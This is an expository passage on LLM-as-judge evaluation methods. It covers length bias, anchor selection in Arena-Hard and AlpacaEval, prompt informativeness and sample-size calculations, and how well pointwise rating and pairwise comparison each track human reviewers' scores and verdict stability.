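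A model can raise its win rate by writing longer answers than the anchor. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo, the anchor at the time, to be concise, it won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. They therefore fitted this formula to the judge's preferences:

P(m beats b on prompt x) = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ·tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

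This formula adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses the logistic curve. Here m is the tested model, b is the anchor, and θ is a model's general strength. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, in standard deviations, and φ measures how much that difference sways the judge. The last term adjusts for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the anchor.

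Setting d to zero gives an estimate of the win rate if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) sorted 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo rated each prompt by how many of seven qualities it had, such as specificity and complexity. The researchers then took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics.

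The judge first writes its own solution to the prompt, then reads the answers of the tested model and the anchor. It chooses one of five verdicts: the first answer is clearly better, slightly better, about equal, slightly worse or clearly worse. It sees every pair in both orders, so 500 prompts yield 1,000 judgments per model, which cost about $20 in 2024. At that price, ranking 22 models with one of them as the anchor costs $420, and comparing all pairs costs $4,620.

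Arena-Hard converts the verdicts into Bradley–Terry strengths, and then converts those strengths back into win rates against the anchor. Arena, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that this gives more stable results than the plain win rate. But with a single anchor and no other adjustments, both methods rank the models in the same order, because a model's strength depends only on its own record against the anchor. If a model wins a share w of its comparisons, its strength is ln(w/(1 − w)) above the anchor's. For a win rate of 75%, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1.

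The weight given to each verdict makes more difference. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), Arena-Hard counts a clear preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. Suppose a model clearly wins 30 judgments, slightly loses 50 and ties 20. By a simple count, its win rate is (30 + 10)/100, or 40%. With Arena-Hard's weights, it is (90 + 10)/(90 + 50 + 20), or 62.5%, so a model can score above 50% even if it loses more often than it wins.

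The same kind of verdict can also produce quite different published scores. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 79.4% against the anchor on the July 2024 leaderboard that Timmli posted in *Arena-Hard-Auto Leaderboard UI*. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* gives the same version 0.666 on a scale from 0 to 1 because it averages the graded verdicts directly.

Arena-Hard can also correct for style by including answer length and the use of headings, bold text and lists as variables in the Bradley–Terry model. In one test, Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for more detailed answers, which raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5. With the correction, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7.

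### Which model makes the best anchor

Benchmark developers have often chosen a strong model as the anchor, assuming that it sets a useful standard. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tested this assumption in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) by using each of 22 models as the anchor in turn. They ran the test on the second version of Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical and logical problems and 250 creative writing prompts.

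Five open-weight judge models each compared the answers of all 231 pairs of models on all 750 prompts, for 173,250 comparisons per judge and 866,250 in total. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each judge's comparisons to get an all-pairs ranking. They then made 22 more rankings, each from the win rates against a single anchor, and used Kendall's tau to compare these with the all-pairs ranking and with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from September 2025.

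The table shows a selection of anchors, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Anchor | Tau with the all-pairs ranking | Tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.905 | 0.543 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

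The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the worst anchor on both measures. The ranking made with o3 as the anchor ordered 21 of the 231 model pairs differently from the all-pairs ranking, compared with 5 for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. Plotted against the anchor's rank, the correlations form an inverted U, highest for mid-ranked anchors and lowest for those at the top and bottom.

The evidence against strong anchors is firmer than the evidence against weak ones. All five judges' rankings were furthest from the all-pairs ranking when o3 was the anchor. Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked low with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, was the second-worst anchor with that judge but a better-than-average anchor with both of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models as judges.

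Weak anchors did fail badly in a smaller test on AlpacaEval's prompts, where the quality of the 11 models varied more. Using Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, as the anchor produced a ranking with a tau of only 0.600 against the all-pairs ranking, compared with 0.964 for Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the kind of model that AlpacaEval uses as its anchor, was the second-worst anchor at 0.782.

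With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the all-pairs ranking had a tau of only 0.495 with the human ranking, meaning it put about 75% of pairs of models in the same order. Six of the 22 single anchors produced rankings closer to the human one, although each used less than a tenth as many comparisons. The best anchor, Qwen3 32B, ordered about 79% of pairs as people did. Some of that lead is probably luck, since the best of 22 similar anchors will usually look better than it is.

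The average anchor came close to the all-pairs ranking for every judge, as the following values of tau with the human ranking show.

| Judge | All pairs | Average single anchor | o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.305 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.295 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.257 |

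For predicting human preferences, comparing all pairs is therefore barely better than using an ordinary anchor on 750 prompts, but avoiding o3 as the anchor helps a lot. This evidence gives less reason to choose carefully among the other 21 anchors. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and o3 left out, the correlation between an anchor's tau with the judge's all-pairs ranking and its tau with the human ranking is only about 0.08, so an anchor that reproduces the first ranking well is no more likely to match the second. For example, Qwen3 235B was the third-worst anchor at reproducing the all-pairs ranking but the second-best at matching the human one.

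Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. For a given judge, tau with the human ranking differed by 0.16 to 0.30 between the best and worst anchors. When judges compared all pairs of models, tau differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. These ranges exaggerate the anchor's importance, because the best and worst of 22 anchors tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges. The standard deviations are a fairer measure and still support the conclusion. They were 0.04 to 0.07 across anchors, depending on the judge, and about 0.07 across judges.

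All these taus are far below the 0.80 that Li and colleagues reported between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena in 2024, and the 0.94 they found after correcting both rankings for style. Their anchor was an early GPT-4, which ranked near the top of the models they tested. Agreement was probably high because the models ranged so widely, from Llama 2 and Vicuna 33B to GPT-4 Turbo. Almost any anchor can separate models that far apart. The 22 models in the later study were more alike, so a poor anchor lowered agreement more.

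### Informative prompts

An anchor that is much better than the other models beats most of them on the same prompts, and those prompts say little about which of the losers is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. An anchor's informativeness, I, is the share of informative prompts, averaged over all pairs of models:

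I = (number of cases in which two models get different verdicts)/(number of prompts × number of pairs)

Suppose that on four prompts, model A wins, loses, ties and loses against the anchor, and model B wins, loses, loses and loses. Only the third prompt is informative, so the informativeness for this pair is 25%.

Mid-ranked anchors do better because more pairs of models get different verdicts against them. If a share p of the models beats the anchor on a prompt and the rest lose, two models picked at random get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 50% when half of the models beat the anchor and 18% when a tenth of them do. If the verdicts are only wins and losses, even a perfectly placed anchor therefore leaves about half of the comparisons between models undecided.

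The five-level verdicts allow somewhat higher informativeness because they distinguish a narrow loss from a clear one. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness ranged from about 45% for o3 to 61% for o3-mini. o3, the strongest model, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so a large share of the comparisons run by Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed only that o3 was better. Anchors with higher informativeness tended to give rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking, and informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation between anchors.

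An unstable judge also produces different verdicts, so some informative prompts don't reflect a real difference between models. Yorke repeated an Arena-Hard evaluation with the same prompts and answers, using GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the outcome changed between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of prompts. Two models with identical answers would therefore appear to differ on about a fifth of the prompts.

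The changes were also concentrated in close calls. Repeating the judgment changed 43.4% of outcomes that had been exact ties in another run, but only about 5% of those with the largest margins. A mid-ranked anchor produces more close calls, so some of the extra information it seems to provide may be random error. But a mid-ranked anchor still gave better rankings in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, which random error alone would not do.

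### How many prompts a ranking needs

Informativeness determines how many prompts a benchmark needs to tell two models apart. Suppose the judge gives A and B different verdicts against the anchor on some prompts, and A has the better verdict on 55% of these. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a sign test, which ignores prompts with equal verdicts, to check whether A's lead on the rest is larger than chance would produce. They accepted a 5% risk of declaring A better when it is not, and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real lead.

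The standard formula for the number of informative prompts, with p for A's share, is:

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))/(p − 0.5))²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. For p = 0.55, n is 617. Dividing n by the anchor's informativeness gives the total number of prompts needed, which is about 1,012 (617/0.61) with the best anchor and about 1,372 (617/0.45) with o3. Both are more than the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard. The table also gives results for larger leads.

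| A's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with the best anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

By the same formula, the benchmark's 750 prompts are enough to detect a lead of about 56 to 44 with the best anchor and 57 to 43 with o3. Models in neighbouring places on a leaderboard often differ by less than that, and the benchmark is too small to tell those models apart.

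The Wilcoxon signed-rank test needs fewer prompts than the sign test because it uses the size of the differences. It gives more weight to a prompt on which A clearly wins and B clearly loses than to one on which A narrowly wins and B ties. In a simulation based on the actual verdicts, it needed about 930 prompts to detect a 55–45 lead, compared with 1,143 for the sign test at the same informativeness of 54%. Arena-Hard has fewer prompts than either test requires.

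Yorke evaluated GPT-4.1 mini three times on Arena-Hard's 500 technical prompts, using the same answers, judge and instructions each time. The model placed 11th, 7th and 11th on a leaderboard of 28 models. Its score changed by only about one point on a 100-point scale, but several other models were within two points of it.

Using more prompts does not make up for a bad anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated their analysis on random samples of 50 to 750 prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average anchor's ranking agreed more closely with the human ranking as sample size increased, and at about 600 prompts it agreed roughly as well as the all-pairs ranking did. The ranking with o3 as the anchor remained far behind even at 750 prompts.

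Using several anchors helps, though less than avoiding the worst one. In a separate analysis, rankings based on one randomly chosen anchor had an average tau of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking, so adding more anchors could raise tau by at most 0.08. Replacing o3 with a random anchor raised tau by about 0.10.

### When to use an anchor and how to choose it

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding a general-purpose anchor whenever the question allows it. If the question is how one particular model compares with all the others, that model is the natural anchor. For example, a team that has developed a new training method can compare it directly with each existing method. The results show how the new method fares against each existing one, but the team should not use them to rank the existing methods.

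Without a natural anchor, an evaluator with up to three models can compare every pair directly. Three models make three pairs, so this takes no more comparisons per prompt than comparing each model with an outside anchor.

A comparison of four or more models may not need a full ranking, because often only a few pairs matter. For example, a team with a new method, a cheaper version and an improved version can compare the new method with a standard one, the improved version with the new method, and the cheaper version with either. It can run only those comparisons and report their win rates.

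Evaluators need a mid-ranked anchor only when they want a full ranking of four or more models. Existing leaderboards can help them exclude the strongest and weakest candidates. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise evaluators to measure the anchor's informativeness on a small sample before the full evaluation, and to publish this measurement with the results.

Ten prompts were enough for a useful check of an anchor's informativeness. The researchers picked between 3 and 22 models at random, had the judge compare each with every candidate anchor on ten prompts, and calculated each anchor's informativeness. They repeated this 30 times for each number of models. The estimates correlated with the values from the full benchmark at 0.86 or higher, and at 0.91 or higher when the sample included eight or more models. The strongest and weakest models were consistently among the three least informative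 anchors.

The check takes little computation if the answers already exist. Testing five candidate anchors against eight models on ten prompts takes 400 comparisons, fewer than evaluating a single model on all 750 prompts. The check works better for excluding bad anchors than for finding the best one. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the anchor gave the ranking closest to the all-pairs ranking, but its informativeness of 57.8% was only average.

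### Replacing the anchor as models improve

A mid-ranked anchor falls in the ranking as developers release better models. More models then beat it on nearly every prompt, so their win rates cluster near 100%.

AlpacaEval's first anchor was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The benchmark's documentation, *AlpacaEval*, reports that GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% against this anchor, which left little room for better models to score higher. Suppose two newer models had win rates of 95% and 98%. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the second would beat the first in about 72% of direct comparisons, which is a large difference in strength. On the leaderboard, the two would be only 3 percentage points apart, or about 24 of the 805 prompts.

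When AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced the anchor with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4's win rate fell to 23.6%, although GPT-4 itself had not become worse. The judge changed at the same time, which may explain part of the drop. The new anchor left more room at the top of the scale but compressed the bottom, where several small models had win rates of 2% to 4%. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) reports AlpacaEval 2.0 results only in an appendix, because the win rates of the models it compares were too close to separate the models reliably.

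Arena-Hard went through a similar change. In July 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.4% against an early version of GPT-4. The second version of the benchmark uses o3-mini as the anchor for technical prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a later, improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 27.4% against o3-mini and 47.2% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompts and the judge also changed, so there is no simple way to convert between the old and new scores.

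While the anchor, prompts and judge stay the same, a rising top score means that models are improving. Changing the anchor interrupts this record of progress, because scores start again from a lower level. A benchmark can connect the old scores to the new ones by running some of the old models against the new anchor.

Dubois and colleagues' formula estimates each model's strength, so it can predict the whole leaderboard with any listed model as the anchor, without new judgments. The prediction depends on the formula's assumptions and is least certain for models that almost always win or lose. For example, GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval's first leaderboard had a standard error of only 0.7 points, but this converts to an error of about 0.16 in Bradley–Terry strength, more than twice the error for a model with a win rate near 50%.

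Both benchmarks were still using old anchors in the second half of 2026. In July, the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, listed GPT-4 Turbo as the anchor for AlpacaEval. Yorke's experiments in October used o3-mini, Arena-Hard's anchor for technical prompts. Arena-Hard's official collection page, lmarena-ai's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, lists April 2025 as its last update.

o3-mini was one of the best anchors for ranking the 22 models in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study. But o3 scores 86.8% against o3-mini on technical prompts, and 92.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than o3, so o3-mini is probably a weak anchor for ranking them.

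## Does comparison order outputs better or only spread the scores?

When comparison matches human ratings better than scoring does, the judge may be ordering the outputs better because it sees them side by side, or it may order them equally well both ways but place its scores in the wrong part of the scale. A developer can easily correct misplaced scores, but that correction won't fix a wrong order.

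Suppose a judge gives three essays a 7, an 8 and a 9, while a teacher gives them a 4, a 6 and an 8 and passes essays from 6 upwards. Raising the judge's pass mark to 8 makes it pass the same essays as the teacher. If the judge had given its lowest score to the best essay, no pass mark would achieve this. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested 17 ways of correcting a judge's scores. Fourteen brought a statistically significant improvement, but the median Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after.

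### Five ways to rate conference papers

Huang and Zhou separated the two explanations in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. They used submissions to the ICLR 2025 conference, which publishes its reviewers' scores, and took the average reviewer score as the correct one. Their sample of 232 papers had 30 from each score level between 2 and 8, plus every available paper at levels 1, 9 and 10. GPT-4o-mini read only titles and abstracts and rated the papers in five ways:

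- In direct rating, the judge scores one paper at a time from 1 to 10, with a short description of each part of the scale.
- In anchor rating, it also sees three similar papers from the previous year's conference with their average reviewer scores.
- In group rating, it sees five papers at once and scores each of them.
- In Elo rating, it compares random pairs. Each paper takes part in ten comparisons on average.
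- In a Swiss tournament, it also compares pairs, but after a random first round it meets papers with similar records.

Elo ratings work as in chess. If R_A and R_B are the papers' current ratings, A's expected result is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A's rating then changes by 32 times the difference between its actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) and the expected one. A paper 100 points ahead has an expected result of 0.64, so it gains 11.5 points if it wins and drops 20.5 if it loses. At the end, Huang and Zhou rescaled the Elo and Swiss ratings so that the lowest became 1 and the highest 10.

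| Method | Spearman correlation with reviewers | Average excess over reviewers' score | Scores between 6 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.422 | 2.13 | 97% |
| Elo | 0.410 | 0.67 | 37% |
| Group rating | 0.388 | 1.98 | 68% |
| Anchor rating | 0.369 | 2.51 | 94% |
| Swiss tournament | 0.080 | 0.04 | 28% |

Direct rating and Elo ordered the papers about equally well. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.127 to 0.151, so either could still have a moderate advantage.

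The placement of the scores differed much more. Direct rating inflated scores by about two points on average and compressed nearly all of them into the range from 6 to 8. One submission proposed drawing the history of a scientific field as a cloud of points. All three reviewers gave it a 1, but the judge gave it a 7, calling the topic timely and the method apparently sound.

Huang and Zhou counted a paper as acceptable if it scored at least 6. By that rule, direct rating identified only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had placed below the threshold, while Elo identified 66.4%. Kappa was 0.034 for direct rating and 0.267 for Elo. The direct ratings still contained useful information, since they ranked a randomly chosen acceptable paper above a randomly chosen unacceptable one with a probability of 0.682, counting ties as half, compared with 0.672 for Elo.

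### Matching the reject rate

To remove the effect of placement, Huang and Zhou gave each method its own cut-off. They did this on a much larger set, having rated all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions by direct rating, Elo and a Swiss tournament. Without the papers that their authors had withdrawn, 8,655 remained, and reviewers had placed 59.5% of these below 6. The recalibration has four steps:

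1. Sort the papers by their direct rating, here the average of three runs.
2. Find the cut-off that puts as close as possible to 59.5% of the papers below it. For direct rating this was 7.67. Averages of three whole numbers move in thirds, so the closest available share was 62.4%.
3. Reject every paper below the cut-off, and compare these verdicts with the reviewers'.
4. Repeat the procedure for Elo and the Swiss tournament, each with its own cut-off.

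The table shows the results before and after. "Caught" is the share of papers below the reviewers' threshold that the method also rejected.

| Method | Calls per paper | Spearman | Caught, cut-off of 6 | Kappa, cut-off of 6 | Caught, matched | Kappa, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 3 | 0.204 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 66.9% | 0.112 |
| Elo | 12.5 | 0.142 | 61.4% | 0.076 | 62.7% | 0.079 |
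| Swiss tournament | 7 | 0.113 | 80.6% | 0.061 | 62.8% | 0.078 |

Direct rating went from last place to first, using 24% as many calls as Elo. Its lead in kappa is small but probably real, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.006 to 0.058. Elo hardly changed because its original cut-off already rejected about the right share of outputs. Elo's advantage at the fixed cut-off therefore came from where the cut-off fell among its scores, not from ordering the outputs better.

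None of these methods is accurate enough to decide which papers a conference should accept. Recalibrated direct rating was right 57.7% of the time, while rejecting every paper would be right 59.5%. The full set is harder than the sample because 61% of its papers have scores between 5 and 7, close to the acceptance threshold.

Direct rating averaged three runs, but Elo used more calls in total. To match Elo's five calls per paper, Huang and Zhou returned to the smaller sample and ran direct rating five times. Averaging raised direct rating's Spearman correlation from 0.396 to 0.482, above Elo's 0.410. Its kappa with a matched cut-off was 0.296, compared with Elo's 0.225. But with the fixed cut-off of 6, kappa stayed at about 0.05 regardless of how many runs they averaged, because the extra runs reduced random error without moving the scores down the scale.

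On the full set, going from 15 to 25 comparisons per paper raised Elo's correlation only from 0.132 to 0.142. The Swiss tournament had a more basic limitation because the papers had only 23 different records after 14 rounds, and 2,404 papers shared the most common one.

### Why graded anchors failed and groups did better

Anchor rating inflated scores even more than direct rating did, although the judge saw real papers with their real scores. Huang and Zhou attribute this to their choice of anchors. They had picked 100 papers on which all reviewers agreed, hoping for stable reference points, but none of these scored above 8 and only 13 scored below 3 or exactly 8. The average score of the three anchors shown with each paper varied even less, with a standard deviation of 0.93, compared with 2.16 for the papers under test.

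The narrow range is probably only part of the explanation. The anchors averaged about 5, so a judge that used them properly should at least have lowered its scores. For the paper on the history of a field, the anchors had scores of 5, 3 and 3, and the judge still gave it a 7. Across the sample, the judge's scores correlated slightly negatively (−0.119) with those of the anchors. The judge evidently made little use of the anchors' scores, and Huang and Zhou did not test whether a wider range of anchors would change that.

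In group rating, the judge also scores papers on a fixed scale, but it can compare the five papers in a group before scoring them. In the first version of the experiment, each group happened to contain papers of nearly equal quality, and the correlation with reviewers was about 0.1. With random groups, the correlation was between 0.278 and 0.343 in single runs and 0.388 after averaging three runs. The paper that had received a 7 now got a 5, a 4 and a 5. Seeing a mixture of papers spread the scores somewhat, even without pairwise comparisons. Papers listed earlier in a prompt tended to score higher.

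Among the LLM methods, group rating also correlated most strongly with later citations. On 126 papers with suitable citation data, its correlation with citation counts was 0.380, compared with 0.308 for Elo, 0.238 for direct rating and 0.568 for the human reviewers. When Huang and Zhou controlled for the reviewers' scores, group rating's correlation was still 0.304, while those of Elo and direct rating were no longer significant. This is one small sample, but it suggests that group rating contains information about later citations that is not in the reviewers' scores.

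### How far the result generalises

GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, was weak at this task, even allowing for disagreement among the reviewers. Two other models did worse with both main methods, direct rating and Elo. Llama 3.3 70B's correlations were near zero, at −0.004 for direct rating and 0.042 for Elo. GPT-oss-120B reached 0.194 with direct rating and 0.035 with Elo, but 0.338 with group rating, even in the unfavourable original groups. In these runs, every method except direct rating used shortened prompts, which may have put Elo at a disadvantage. Only Llama's results gave any sign in favour of comparison, and its highest correlation, from the Swiss tournament, was still a weak 0.140. A stronger judge that reads whole papers might behave differently. GPT-4o-mini did better with abstracts than with machine-written summaries of the papers, and the study did not test the full text.

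The Elo method could also be improved by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons at once. Elo ratings change after every comparison, so they depend on the order of the comparisons, and fitting the model avoids this. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* describes an earlier finding that the Bradley–Terry model has a small, consistent advantage over counting wins when the judge compares only some of the pairs.

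Part of Elo's good placement came from the rescaling, which depends on the highest- and lowest-rated papers in the pool. Suppose three papers have Elo ratings of 1,200, 1,500 and 1,600. On a scale from 1 to 10, the middle one gets 1 + 9 × 300/400, or about 7.8. If the weakest paper were rated 800 instead, the middle one would get about 8.9, although its own rating had not changed. Comparison does not reliably spread the scores or put them in the right place. With GPT-oss-120B, the rescaling put 75% of the papers between 5.5 and 6.5 under Elo, and raised the average Swiss score to almost four points above the reviewers' average.

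Recalibration requires knowing the true reject rate. A conference can estimate it from previous years, as *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did in setting an acceptance rate of 31.4%. A company that screens a chatbot's answers may have no such figure, and the share of bad answers can change with every update.

A cut-off matched to a known rate also makes scoring relative. If every submission improved by the same amount, the method would still reject 59.5% of them. A developer who needs an absolute standard has to correct the scores using a sample that people have graded.

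A cut-off such as 7.67 also applies to only one judge and prompt. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) argues that comparisons are less sensitive to shifts in the scale, so a ranking should hold when the model or prompt changes, as long as the preferences stay reasonably consistent. It proposes using such a ranking to find papers near the acceptance threshold and give them extra human reviews. A rough order is enough for this purpose, so the scores don't need a fixed meaning.

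### Studies that found better papers by comparison

An earlier study with the same model, *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), was much more favourable to comparison. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini compare random pairs from 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024, ranked the papers with a Bradley–Terry model, and accepted as many as the conference had. In their alternative system, the model wrote three reviews of each paper and combined them into one rating. The table shows how often other papers later cited the accepted ones.

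| How the papers were selected | Average citations |
|---|---|
| Comparison by GPT-4o-mini | 20.00 |
| Human reviewers | 19.36 |
| Rating by GPT-4o-mini | 11.41 |
| At random | 8.56 |

The gap between comparison and rating is large partly because most ratings were a 6 or a 7. The conference accepted 31% of submissions, so any cut-off that accepted that share was likely to fall inside a large block of papers with equal ratings. Recalibration cannot separate those papers. Huang and Zhou's averages over three runs split some of these blocks.

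The comparison system also used far more computation. Its three million comparisons amount to about 420 calls per paper, whereas the rating system made four. The study did not test 420 ratings per paper. But the gains from comparison slowed after about 100,000 comparisons, or 14 calls per paper, close to the 12.5 that Huang and Zhou used on their full set. The number of calls therefore explains only part of the difference. The prompts also differed, because Zhang and colleagues included the main text of each paper.

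The choice of target probably matters too. The comparison ranking selected 918 (41%) of the 2,235 papers that people accepted, while a random choice would have selected 31%. Zhang and colleagues' counts give a kappa of about 0.14 between the ranking and the conference's decisions. Huang and Zhou found kappas of 0.118 for recalibrated direct rating and 0.095 for Elo against the following year's decisions. Three million comparisons of whole papers thus agreed with human decisions only slightly more closely than three scores per abstract did, although the sets differ because Zhang and colleagues counted withdrawn papers as rejections.

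The ranking's success with citations may be partly due to factors other than quality. Compared with the human reviewers' top papers, its top papers had abstracts more like others at the conference, and more of them came from ten institutions (37.2% against 26.7%). Papers on popular topics or from well-known laboratories attract citations regardless of quality. The mix of research areas was not the main reason for the ranking's success, because matching the human reviewers' mix lowered the average only from 20.00 to 18.97 citations.

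Zheng, Yao and colleagues made a closer comparison by running Zhang and colleagues' method and two scoring systems, AI Scientist and AgentReview, on 634 ICLR 2025 submissions, using the same three models for each. The table shows Spearman correlations with the reviewers' scores.

| Model | Comparison | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.264 | 0.311 | 0.050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.235 | 0.166 | 0.107 |
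| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.302 | 0.303 | 0.264 |

Comparison beat AgentReview with every model but had no consistent advantage over AI Scientist. The design of the scoring system therefore mattered as much as the choice between scoring and comparison. The effect of placement appears again with GLM-4.5-Air, where comparison and AI Scientist had practically equal correlations, but kappa for the acceptance decisions was 0.126 with comparison and 0.048 with AI Scientist.

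Training can improve how well a model orders papers by comparing them. Zheng, Yao and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to compare papers from their titles and abstracts, which raised its correlation from 0.084 to 0.409. DeepReview, a model trained to score papers, reached 0.297 with 7 billion parameters and 0.401 with 14 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained to compare was clearly better at ordering papers, even though it was trained on a subset of DeepReview's papers.

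### Order hidden by ties

Recalibration leaves tied outputs tied, so comparison is most likely to improve the order by breaking ties. Reading the judge's probabilities can also break them, with less computation. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on political texts, measuring fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements and grandstanding in congressional hearings. Comparison did better than plain scores, which clustered on a few numbers. Scores weighted by the judge's probabilities did as well as comparison or better. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 72B with five examples in the prompt. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.

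| Text | Spearman, weighted scores | Spearman, comparison | Typical error, weighted scores | Typical error, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Advertisements | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Hearings | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Weighted scores ordered the outputs better than comparison did on all three sets, but comparison gave better placement on two. This fits Huang and Zhou's explanation, although comparison may have had an advantage on placement because the correct values came from a Bradley–Terry model of human comparisons. Weighting did little for Llama 3.3 70B, which was so confident that its scores for the advertisements stayed bunched together.

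Other tasks provide better evidence that comparison improves the order itself. *LCES* (2025) reports that comparing school essays gave higher Spearman correlations than the methods it was tested against, on most essay questions and models. The study of medical questions cites search-engine research in which comparing documents improved rankings by an average of more than 10% over scoring them. In *JudgmentBench*, the attorneys' judgments correlated with the intended order at 0.908 when they compared outputs and 0.150 when they used rubrics, though the rubrics themselves caused part of the gap. *Correct Looks Better* also found that comparison improved the order, mainly with weaker judges.

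The clearest case is Landesberg's experiment, in which GPT-5 could usually pick the better of two answers that it had scored equally. Its accuracy on these pairs was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart, so the judge was detecting real differences. No new cut-off could have recovered these differences, because the scores were equal. Each score came from a single call, so it remains unclear whether averaging several calls would have recovered them.

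Landesberg's data also suggest that this matters most when a judge has to choose among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts lead to better answers from every model, and a judge can raise its overall correlation by recognizing them, even if it can't tell which of four answers to one prompt is best.

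## Do inconsistent verdicts spoil a ranking?

A ranking by comparison combines thousands of verdicts, and LLM judges often contradict themselves. A judge may change its verdict when it compares the same pair again, or when the two answers swap places. It may also rate A above B, B above C and C above A, a cycle that no ranking can reproduce. Critics conclude that such verdicts make the ranking unreliable. Defenders of pairwise comparison reply that most contradictions involve outputs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong verdict does little harm.

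### Changes from run to run

In Yagubyan's test of two small OpenAI judges, the flip rate averaged 13.6% across 29 questions, but most of the flips came from 15 of them, mainly about coding, writing and reasoning. The rate averaged 23.6% on those 15 questions and 2.9% on the other 14. Three runs were enough on average for a 90% chance of matching the majority verdict of 50 runs, but the 15 unstable questions needed 15 runs for the same chance.

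Yagubyan warns that about 14 outcomes in a 100-question benchmark would be wrong in any single run, enough to reverse close rankings. How often rankings reverse depends on the number of questions. Suppose the judge's usual verdict favours model A on 55 of 100 questions and model B on 45, and each verdict has a 13.6% chance of going the other way. A then wins 53.6 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4, and B comes out ahead in about 11% of runs. With 500 questions in the same proportions, B comes out ahead in less than 1% of runs.

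Developers can reduce the flips by setting the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. This cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Repeating a single prompt, however many times, would not reveal this instability.

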